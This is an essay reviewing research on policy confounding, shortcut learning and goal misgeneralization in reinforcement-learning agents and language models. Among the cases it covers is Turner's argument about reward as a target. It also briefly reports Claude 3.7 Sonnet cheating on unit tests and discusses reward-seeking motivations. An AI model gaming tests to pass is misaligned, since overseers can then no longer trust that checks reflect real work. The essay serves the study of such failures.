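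Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy allows an agent to drop a variable from a minimal Markov representation, the policy confounds the remaining variables. If those variables gave the same predictions under observation as under intervention, the smaller representation would work in every state, and the larger one would not have been minimal. The theorem shows when a shortcut is available, but not that an agent will take it. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would not take it, because it has no variables to drop. A neural network is vulnerable because it can learn to treat two states alike.

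### Experiments in three gridworlds

The team compared two standard methods, PPO and DQN. PPO is a policy gradient method and learns on-policy. DQN learns the value of each action and is off-policy. It keeps past experience in a *replay buffer*, so it also learns from what earlier versions of its policy did. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

The experiments also used two small environments besides the Frozen T-Maze. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor and open the door at the other end. It always starts near the key in training, but in the test it starts near the door, without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns to cross a grid along the top row, and in the test a road sign forces it down to the bottom row. Diversion shows that policy confounding doesn't depend on faulty memory, because the agent's observations always include its row.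 The agent can ignore that information in training because it never leaves the top row.

In all three environments, PPO's returns in the training and test versions both rose at first. Its test return then fell as the agent committed to one route, while its training return stayed high. DQN continued to do well in both versions long after it had settled on an optimal policy.

PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show that old data caused the difference in results. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the size of DQN's buffer. DQN coped with the ice when the buffer could hold 100,000 steps of experience, but its test return declined when the buffer could hold only 10,000, because it soon contained only data from recent and very similar policies. In these runs, DQN's rate of random actions fell to zero after 20,000 steps. When the team kept the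 rate at 0.1, DQN coped with the ice even with the small buffer.

For PPO, they replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and improved generalization in Diversion, but it didn't help in Key2Door. A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), helps explain why. It uses a slightly different Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key. Suau calculated how often an agent at location 6, close to the door, would be carrying the key. The two columns on the right are explained below.

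| Probability of the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

This version has only two actions, left and right, so a random action is the best one half the time. An agent that acts randomly 20% of the time and perfectly otherwise would therefore take the best action 90% of the time, as in the bottom row. It would arrive without the key about once in a thousand visits. Even an agent that moved entirely at random would have the key 83% of the time, so the corridor itself creates part of this correlation, and the policy makes it nearly perfect.

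### Why the details of the training method matter

*Bad Habits* attributes the problem to narrow, on-policy data. Suau's later results complicate that explanation because they include an on-policy method that avoids the failure.

A policy gradient method has to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. One option is to use Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Most methods use the *advantage* instead, which is Q(s, a) minus the average value of being in that situation. If the critic distinguishes situations only by Φ(s), Suau shows that the advantage equals

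A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among cases that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. The first factor gives rare cases more weight than common ones.

At location 6, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore strongly reinforces moving right when the agent has the key, and neither reinforces nor discourages it when the agent doesn't. With advantages, as the table shows, training soon has almost no effect in the common case, where the agent has the key, but strongly discourages moving right on the rare visits without it.

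PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the test versions of all three gridworlds, and agents trained on Q-values did badly. The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* had also used advantages, but most implementations *normalise* advantages, rescaling them in each batch of data before updating the network. Suau suspected that this cancels the benefit. When he normalised the advantages in Key2Door, the agents failed the test.

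Suau's explanation may be incomplete. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of shortest paths, whereas those trained on Q-values settled on one path for each colour. The first group may have kept using the signal because their location never became a reliable substitute for it, rather than because rare cases counted for more. Suau also found that larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. Learning from its own data doesn't make an agent certain to fail in this way, since whether these agents failed depended partly on a rescaling step that most PPO users never think about.

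### Timers, clouds and unfamiliar postures

Researchers had reported similar failures before these failures had a common name. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving forward. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that could see only the scoreboard reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. When the team blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. They use the term *observational overfitting* for relying on features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works.

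The timer is a clear case of policy confounding, because the time indicates where Sonic is only if the agent plays the level the same way every time. Suau and colleagues built a small gridworld on this principle, where an agent can choose all its moves by watching the clock. An agent can therefore come to rely on something irrelevant, as well as ignore something it needs. The clouds that Song and colleagues' maps also highlighted are a more doubtful case, though Suau and colleagues count them as policy confounding too. The background scrolls as Sonic runs, whatever policy the agent follows, so the clouds seem more like the grass in the cow photographs.

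Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested 160 agents that controlled simulated walking robots. They let one agent run the robot, then handed control to another, separately trained agent. They took the handover points from the first agent's most successful runs, so the robot was in a position to carry on. With a humanoid robot, PPO agents normally failed 3.9% of the time, but they failed 81.6% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. For SAC, an off-policy method, failures rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. With a four-legged robot, which is much easier to balance, agents trained with either method failed less than 5% of the time after a handover. The humanoid agents kept their balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture that differed from agent to agent.

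Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding. It could also be inexperience: an agent that has never been in a posture may not know what to do in it, even if it has learned no misleading correlation. The handover test can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that off-policy training offers less protection than the DQN results might suggest.

### The search for larger examples

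Some evidence comes from larger environments, but most of it is indirect. Suau cites *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023), a study of a system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The study found that the learned model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly. This would be expected if the model relies on regularities produced by its usual policy, but a shortage of data would have a similar effect.

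Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, give a clearer demonstration in a small cross-shaped grid. Each of its four training versions has its own background colour and starting position, and the goal is always in the centre. If the agent takes the shortest route, the colour predicts which way it should move. If it wanders into the other arms first, it sees each colour paired with every direction, and the correlation disappears. The shortcut therefore depends on both the designers' pairing of colours with starting positions and the agent's efficiency. Making agents wander before each episode improved test results here and in larger environments, including one based on the shooter game Doom. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported mixed results on Procgen. The tests in larger environments compare scores, so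 they don't show that breaking a correlation caused the improvement.

Failures in large games are easy to find, but many involve correlations that the agents did not create. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of 17 Atari games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is. They play worse if the paddle stops moving while the ball comes towards them. But the opponent's programming creates that correlation, and an agent pressing buttons at random would encounter it too. The same is true of the coin in CoinRun and of the cues that Yang and colleagues put into their prompts. The best evidence for policy confounding in a large environment would be a correlation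 that is weak under random behaviour, gets stronger as the agent improves, and then misleads it. None of these studies of larger environments measures all three.

### From an ignored variable to a wrong goal

Suau and colleagues designed their gridworlds to exhibit policy confounding, and they explicitly leave open how common it is in realistic settings. The claim that classifier evidence can understate the problem is therefore well supported, but there is hardly any evidence about how often it does.

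Ignoring information is also different from having the wrong goal. A robot that arrives at the hatch with an empty tray may have the goal of reaching the depot, or it may have the goal of delivering parcels and act as if it were carrying one because it always has been at this point in its route. In Key2Door, the same ambiguity arises when the agent heads for the door without the key. A third possibility is that the agent has no goal and has merely learned to move right. In a corridor with two actions, all three explanations predict the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with simple devices would do little to distinguish them.

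An experiment on learning from preferences comes closer to showing an agent learn a wrong goal. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built gridworlds in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recorded runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water is a sign of success, although the agent could settle the water by stopping anywhere. The team trained a reward model on comparisons between recorded runs, then trained an agent on that reward with PPO. In some of the five training runs for a task, the reward model learned to reward the misleading feature, and the agent ended up with low true reward.

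Here a correlation created by behaviour did produce a wrong objective, but through a separate reward model trained on data collected beforehand. The agent's reward signal was therefore already wrong when it started learning. This leaves open whether policy confounding can give an agent the wrong goal when its reward is correct.

One could test this with a larger version of the warehouse, in which the robot sometimes drops its parcel until it becomes skilled. At intervals during training, the experimenters would place the robot at an unfamiliar starting point with an empty tray, a parcel in plain view and a blocked aisle. If early versions of the robot fetched the parcel, but later ones went around the obstruction and reached the hatch without it, this would be strong evidence that the robot had acquired the wrong goal as it became more skilled. A second group of robots, whose trays the experimenters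 emptied at random throughout training, would show whether the disappearance of failed deliveries from the data was responsible.

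## The view that acting on the world corrects shortcuts

In the Frozen T-Maze, a skilled agent could rely on its location and still earn the full reward, so nothing in its recent experience discouraged the habit. Many other false rules reduce the agent's reward. If the warehouse robot started to treat every green light as the light above the hatch, it would carry parcels to fire exits and vending machines and earn nothing there, and training would make such trips rarer. A classifier that relies on grass is never corrected in this way, because its dataset is fixed.

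People who make this argument reject premise 3. They accept that an agent may pick up a false correlation early on, but they expect it to lose reward by acting on the correlation and then unlearn it. If they are right, the classifier evidence overstates the danger. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite case, in which a learner with a fixed dataset doesn't know what would have followed from actions that nobody took and can't try them to find out.

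### Watching a driver and driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows what acting adds, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network learns to drive by *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning of a policy from the recorded actions of another agent or person. The recording pairs camera images that include the dashboard with the driver's actions.

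To put made-up numbers on it, say the recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time. The light lags the brake by one frame. It is on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 95 of those. It is off in the other 900, and he is braking in 5. These data are *observational*, meaning that they come from watching somebody act for his own reasons, and they give

P(brake | light on) = 0.95

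P(brake | light off) = 5/900 ≈ 0.006.

Now a mechanic disconnects the light from the brake and switches it on and off at random. The driver is watching the road and takes no notice, so he brakes in about a tenth of the frames either way:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.10.

These data are *interventional*: somebody has set a variable from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it.

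A network that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames, and it would do about as well on new frames of the same driver. The ten frames it gets wrong include all five in which the driver began to brake. When the network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

An agent that drives for itself, and loses reward when it hits something, doesn't need the mechanic. It controls the brake but not the light, and that is enough to expose the rule, because when a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the agent drives on and loses reward.

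### Causal confusion in copied policies

The copied driver's mistake is usually called *causal confusion*, which means that the policy treats something that accompanies the expert's actions as a cause of them. To produce it deliberately, de Haan and colleagues showed a learner the expert's previous action in five standard control tasks, including the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts tend to repeat their actions from one moment to the next, so the previous action predicts the next one well. A second learner had the same network and demonstrations but was not shown the previous action.

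Both learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When they had to play, the learner with the hint needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong it had the lower error on the held-out recordings but also the lower score in the game. De Haan and colleagues see the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy with access to the car's past positions fitted held-out demonstrations better than one without, but it covered less distance (145 units against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.7 around the higher figure.

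The repair relied on running policies in the environment. The team trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, which amounts to training a large family of policies that each rely on different variables. They then ran some of these policies, recorded only the total reward of each run, and shifted towards the subsets that scored well. On MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this method found the right variables within tens of runs. It also raised the Atari scores, which reached the level of the learner without the hint in Pong and UpNDown.

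This is good evidence that a little interaction can remove a shortcut that supervised learning can't detect, but the two stages differed in more than interaction. The copied policy never received a reward, while the repair used one. The repair also chose from a ready-made family of policies that was sure to include one that didn't use the hint, and an ordinary agent isn't given such a family. The team's tests of GAIL are a fairer comparison, because GAIL compares the learner's own runs with the expert's and doesn't use the task's reward. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the hint, though it needed around 1,500 runs.

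Better analysis of the recordings would not have been enough in MountainCar. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707. A standard test for causes measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. Because the game is deterministic, the previous state and action already determine the current state, and all three figures fell below 0.03 bits. The test would therefore have rejected the two real causes along with the previous action.

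However, correcting a shortcut requires an intervention or outside knowledge, and a designer can supply either in place of the learner. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case in which the misleading variable is the previous action, and its method doesn't interact with the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading variables by changing the state in which a run starts, without using the expert's reward or querying the expert further.

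### Two agents with one stream of experience

An agent that learns by copying neither receives rewards nor acts while it learns, so either lack could explain its failures. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these explanations by training agents in pairs. The active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own experience. The passive agent has the same architecture and learns from the same batches of data in the same order, including the rewards, but it plays only when the researchers test it. They call this method *tandem learning*.

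Across 57 games, the passive agent usually did much worse than the active one. Both agents had seen the same states, actions and rewards, so neither the amount of data nor access to reward can explain the gap. After 100 million steps, the two agents would have chosen different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited.

Different starting weights might have caused the failure, so the team removed that difference too. They trained an agent for a while, froze a copy of it, and went on training the original on games that the copy played. The two had the same weights when the copy was frozen, but the original's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

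Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. A good player rarely takes bad actions, so many value estimates fit its games equally well but disagree about the actions it avoids, which is another case of underspecification. If the passive agent overrates one of those actions, it will choose it when it plays, because nothing in its training corrected the estimate. An active agent with the same mistaken estimate takes the action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate.

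The team also measured how much acting was enough by letting the passive agent play and mixing the resulting experience into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the data was the agent's own, and disappeared when half was. Making the active agent choose random actions more often also helped the passive agent, though that changes what the data covers rather than who produces it.

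This experiment controls for as much as any comparison of fixed data with an agent's own data, and it supports the view that acting corrects shortcuts. But it doesn't test whether an agent will drop a false cue that works throughout training. The passive agents failed at the same game they had been trained on, because their estimates for rare actions were wrong. Acting also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. An agent tries the actions it overrates and discovers the error, but it avoids those it underrates unless exploration leads it to try them, so a robot that underrates the parcel shelf may never learn that it was wrong.

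### New levels and new buildings

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline learning on all 16 Procgen games. The online agents learned with PPO while playing the games. The offline agents learned from a fixed set of a million steps recorded from trained PPO agents on 200 levels. On 100 new levels, every offline method scored below PPO. Behaviour cloning scored highest of the offline methods, ahead of those designed to use the recorded rewards.

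That ranking suggests that lack of access to reward doesn't explain the offline agents' weaker results. A more likely explanation is that their data covered too few situations. PPO had learned from its own early mistakes, while the recordings came from players who no longer made such mistakes. When the team added games by a half-trained PPO agent, cloning still performed best among the offline methods. Data from more levels, up to 100,000, improved results on new levels, while more data from the same number of levels did not.

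We also can't conclude from the scores that offline agents had learned more shortcuts, because they also scored below PPO on the levels they had trained on. Mediratta and colleagues say that existing methods typically underfit these games. When trained and tested on a single level, the offline methods matched PPO in most games. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, likewise attribute much of the shortfall in offline methods to states outside the training data, and find that low-quality data with wide coverage can help. Part of the gap may also be due to the methods available at the time. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a model of the game learned from recordings, and these agents beat earlier offline methods on new levels of seven Procgen games.

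*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO with behaviour cloning in Habitat, a simulator in which an agent finds its way through scanned buildings. Both agents trained from scratch in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and destination in each. The cloned agent learned from shortest paths computed by a planner, and the PPO agent learned from its own attempts. On routes from the training set, the cloned agent reached the destination about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than the PPO agent. On new routes in the same buildings, the PPO agent succeeded 96.75% of the time, more often than the cloned agent. It also did better in 14 unfamiliar buildings.

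Song then gave the cloned agent twice as many demonstrations. It nearly caught up with PPO on a score that gives full credit only for the shortest path, but it still reached fewer destinations. Song hypothesizes that PPO uses temporal-difference learning to combine parts of failed trips into new routes. But Song's formula for PPO adds up the rewards the agent collected after each step and doesn't use the estimated value of the next state, so it isn't clear how much PPO combined them. A simpler explanation may be that PPO had practised getting back on course after wrong turns, while the planner's demonstrations didn't include any.

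The data therefore differed in quantity and in coverage, and the agents also received different help. PPO's reward at each step was

r = d_before − d_after − 0.0001,

where d is the walking distance to the destination, with a bonus of 2.5 for arriving. Computing d requires a true map of the building. Without the distance terms, PPO failed completely. Its success came from acting combined with a running commentary on whether each step led the right way, which is a long way from the warehouse robot's single reward at the hatch.

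### Examples and rewards in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice after the initial training on text. They can train the model to reproduce sample answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), or let it produce its own answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images and is small by current standards.

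In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. The other task was navigating city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The team also tried changes in appearance. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

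| Change between training and test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, streets in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, streets in images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
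| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row. Reinforcement learning does better in every row. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the fine-tuned model kept answering with compass points.

The starting model had already gone through some supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the original Llama model failed every time, because the answers were too rambling to score. In the reinforcement learning runs, a checking program also reported what was wrong with the model's answer, and the model could try again. Sample answers don't provide this feedback. In the text version of the card game, with computation held equal, the gain under the new rule rose from 0.48 percentage points with one check to 5.99 with ten.

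The shortcut "face cards count as 10, whatever the prompt says" gave the right answer in every training game under both methods. A model that followed it would have earned full reward, so acting could not have exposed the mistake. Acting and seeing the consequences therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning did better on the changed card values. Reinforcement learning may have done less than fine-tuning to disrupt the starting model's habit of reading the rules. A further test by Chu and colleagues fits this explanation. When reinforcement learning started from a model that had undergone too much supervised fine-tuning, it couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept falling back on the old one.

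A follow-up, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), attributes the difference largely to data and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning examples. If that approach holds up, some of the benefit attributed to acting comes from the choice of training examples.

### Which correlations an agent can break

Whether acting corrects a shortcut depends on what keeps the underlying correlation in place. It helps to separate three cases:

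- A *breakable* correlation fails in some situation that the agent's own actions bring about, and relying on it there costs reward.
- A *built-in* correlation holds in every training level, whatever the agent does.
- A *self-made* correlation holds only as long as the agent keeps to its current policy. This is policy confounding.

An agent that drives can break the correlation between the brake light and braking, and an agent that acts can correct the inflated estimates that passive agents form. The optimists' best evidence comes from such cases. Mediratta and colleagues measured overall scores, as did Song, so their results don't show which correlations, if any, acting removed.

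In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end. This correlation is built into the levels, and no action can separate the two, so acting cannot correct the shortcut. The fixed card values in Chu and colleagues' game are also built in. The correlations studied in imitation learning are built in too, as long as the learner only watches. Suau distinguishes these from policy confounding because the learner does not contribute to them.

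Self-made correlations are a problem for the view that acting on the world corrects shortcuts. The agent could break them by acting differently, but it gets full reward as long as it keeps to its policy. A correlation can also change category during training. In the warehouse, the link between reaching the hatch and getting rewarded is breakable while the robot still drops parcels, and becomes self-made once it stops dropping them. If the operators had bolted the parcel to the tray from the start, the link would have been built in.

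Short training episodes can end before the agent's own actions bring about a situation in which it would fail. In the Monster Gridworld, the game with shields and apples from *Goal Misgeneralization*, shields earn no reward but destroy any monster that runs into the agent. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields made sense throughout. In longer tests, they often destroyed every monster and then went on collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in episodes of 200 steps. Training episodes of 100 steps were long enough to prevent this, because they included time after the agents had destroyed the monsters.

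Correction also requires that training continue. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that kept following a misleading partner despite repeated penalties, when standing still would have scored better. The agent could observe its rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. But following had always been right in training, and nobody was updating the network during the test.

### When correction comes too late

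Even a breakable correlation may be expensive to break. *Goal Misgeneralization* demonstrates this in the Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for each tree it cuts down on a 10 by 10 grid. There are ten trees at first. Whenever there are fewer, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where n is the number of trees left, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, a new one appears every three or four steps on average. With one tree left, it takes about twelve steps. With none, it takes a million. The best policy is to cut freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce.

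The agent learned continually in 256 copies of this world, which never reset. At first it moved at random and rarely cut anything. While it was still bad at cutting, cutting faster always brought more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish "cut as fast as possible" from "cut sustainably". Once it became good at cutting, reward peaked, the trees vanished from most of the copies, and the agent got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone. The forests recovered, and it settled into a policy that usually kept between six and nine trees standing. Runs with other random seeds followed the same pattern.

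It is unclear whether the agent had the wrong goal at its peak. It may have valued future reward all along but not known that new trees depend on old ones, since it had hardly ever seen a grid with few trees. Its behaviour would have looked the same either way, and in both cases losing the forest was the experience that corrected it.

The agent recovered only because r_min was slightly above zero. Even with every copy bare, a tree would still appear somewhere about once in 4,000 steps, and the agent could start again. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the agent cut down all the trees as before, and they never grew back. Every action then earned zero reward, so the agent could not learn what it should have done.

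## The view that a goal is a different kind of thing from a classifier's shortcut

The tree-cutting agent's behaviour didn't reveal whether it had the wrong goal or only a false belief about where trees come from. This question doesn't arise for a classifier that relies on grass, because its only mistake is giving the wrong label. This difference leads to the objection that a goal is a different kind of thing from a shortcut, so evidence about shortcuts is a poor guide to goals, whatever data the agent learns from.

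A shortcut is a cue that a decision depends on. A goal is a result that behaviour tends to bring about, even if the usual route is blocked. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a warehouse hatch in a blue wall. It might use the colour as a sign to put the parcel down, which would be a shortcut. It would be much stranger for the robot to search the building for blue walls and park beside them, as if reaching them were its goal. Classifier experiments show that networks readily learn to use cues such as colour, but not that they learn to seek them out.

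### What reward does during training

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent need not aim at reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, and nothing in that procedure requires the network to represent the number or have it as a goal. Textbooks can lead people to assume otherwise because they describe the agent's task as maximizing reward.

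In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing trash and bins, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise trash and carry it to the bin. Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but no computation about the button has ever led to an update, so training has given it no tendency to act for the button's sake. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as a general claim and wrote that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

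Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A warehouse robot of this kind would rather trip its reward sensor with an empty tray than deliver a parcel past a broken sensor. Turner thinks reward probably won't be the main aim of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, though in 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

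Turner responds to the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it.

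This answer amounts to premise 1 of the argument from classifiers, that several solutions earn the same score in training. Turner expects agents to end up optimizing "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", which is a proxy. He also says that a similar lesson applies to the loss, the measure of error that trains a classifier, so his main point doesn't separate agents from classifiers. That point does correct the misleading picture of an agent that knows what the reward is for and settles for something easier. A robot could learn to go to the depot without ever having represented a delivery.

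Turner's account may also change which proxy we should expect. If training builds on computations the network is already running, the agent might come to rely on a feature it was using when the reward arrived, rather than one that is simple for a classifier to learn. Turner suggests something like this in a footnote, where he says that if you already run away from wolves, it's easy to learn to run away from bears. But the essay contains no experiment that measures this effect, so for now it gives us a reason to doubt predictions based on classifiers but not a way to make better ones.

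### How reward could still become the target

Turner's argument is strongest when reward and task completion always coincide in training. If the depot sensor also fires at a waving arm and the robot discovers this, a policy of doing whatever fires the sensor will get more reward than a policy of only delivering parcels. The advantage could grow if the robot trains on many tasks with faulty sensors, because a tendency to pursue reward would increase its reward in all of them. Turner grants that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-directed computations in this way, but he points out that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

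Language models raise a different problem because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so computations about reward could be reinforced from the first update. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that it isn't true by definition that agents aim at reward, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. His example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that cheated on unit tests (short programs that check whether code works). The cheating is good evidence that a model can pursue the signal at the expense of the outcome. It doesn't show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model that aimed only to make the tests pass would also have cheated.

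Some systems do aim at reward because their designers built them to. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), one participant pointed to tree search, which compares possible sequences of actions by the reward they would bring. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, combined such a search with learned rules of thumb. Turner agreed with much of this. A shortcut could still enter such a system through the learned part, for example if that part overvalued positions that merely looked like winning ones.

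*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares these possibilities. An AI might pursue reward, follow a collection of habits suited to different contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and any of these could produce behaviour that does very well under reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training but radically different results in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them. So even if Turner is right that reward isn't the default target, we still can't tell from the training score which of the other candidates an agent has learned.

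### Telling a goal from a habit

If goals are different from cues, there should be some way to tell when an agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that is directed at something, whatever goes on inside the network. They test whether an agent with some goal would be more likely to produce a given path than a device that merely reacts to its input. This calculation can be done in full in the gridworld.

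Every accessible square counts as a possible goal for the agent, and all goals are equally likely beforehand. The agent heads for its goal but makes a random move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. The device responds only to the kind of cell ahead of it in the direction of its last move: empty, wall, start or goal. Its rule assigns one move to each kind, again with some random moves mixed in. With four kinds of cell and four possible moves, there are only 4⁴ = 256 such rules. None of them is likely to produce a direct route to a distant square from an arbitrary starting point.

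The researchers scripted four kinds of path. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Scripted path | Agent | Device | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
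| Random moves for 50 steps, unless it meets a familiar route and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A path to the wrong square looks just as goal-directed as a path to the right one, which is what the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. To work out which goal the agent is pursuing, one can rank the candidates by

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R),

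which multiplies how well a goal R predicts the path τ by how plausible R was to begin with.

This is a modest success. The goal-directed paths were constructed as shortest routes, and the calculation assumes that agents mostly take shortest routes, so the correct explanation was among the candidates from the start. The devices could also observe very little. A network that had memorised one direction for every square could produce the same direct routes to a fixed destination, and the test would classify it as an agent.

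The opposite problem might arise in CoinRun. "Keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" sounds like a reaction to what lies ahead. If the devices received a little more of the screen as input, one of them might explain the agent's behaviour about as well as a goal does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that systems made up of several agents don't fit the scheme. The test therefore measures how much better a goal explains behaviour than a chosen set of simpler alternatives. Experiments would still have to establish whether the preferences of trained maze agents are coherent enough to count as goals. Anyone who says that goals differ in kind from shortcuts would need a sharper boundary than this test provides.

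### Why classifiers have no separate goal

Langosco and colleagues think that reinforcement learning lets us separate what a system can do from what it is trying to do. An agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment responds to its actions, and its goal to what it treats as rewarding. The CoinRun agent evidently has the capabilities, because it gets over the pits and past the enemies, but it then runs past the coin.

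A classifier has no environment to understand in this sense, because its answer doesn't affect the next picture. If it labels a cow on a beach "seashore", we could say it failed to recognise a cow or succeeded in recognising a beach. Langosco and colleagues point to a similar puzzle about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have asked whether these expose bugs or show that the classifier is using real features of the data. The test with agents and devices wouldn't help here, because the path has only one step, and for any goal that predicts a single answer there is a simple rule that predicts it too.

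The difference becomes less sharp over many pictures. Geirhos and colleagues' network, which sorted stars from moons by position, would presumably classify stars in the moons' corners as moons reliably, which looks a lot like competence at the wrong task. Langosco and colleagues describe unreliable features in supervised learning and wrong goals in agents as two forms of competent misgeneralization.

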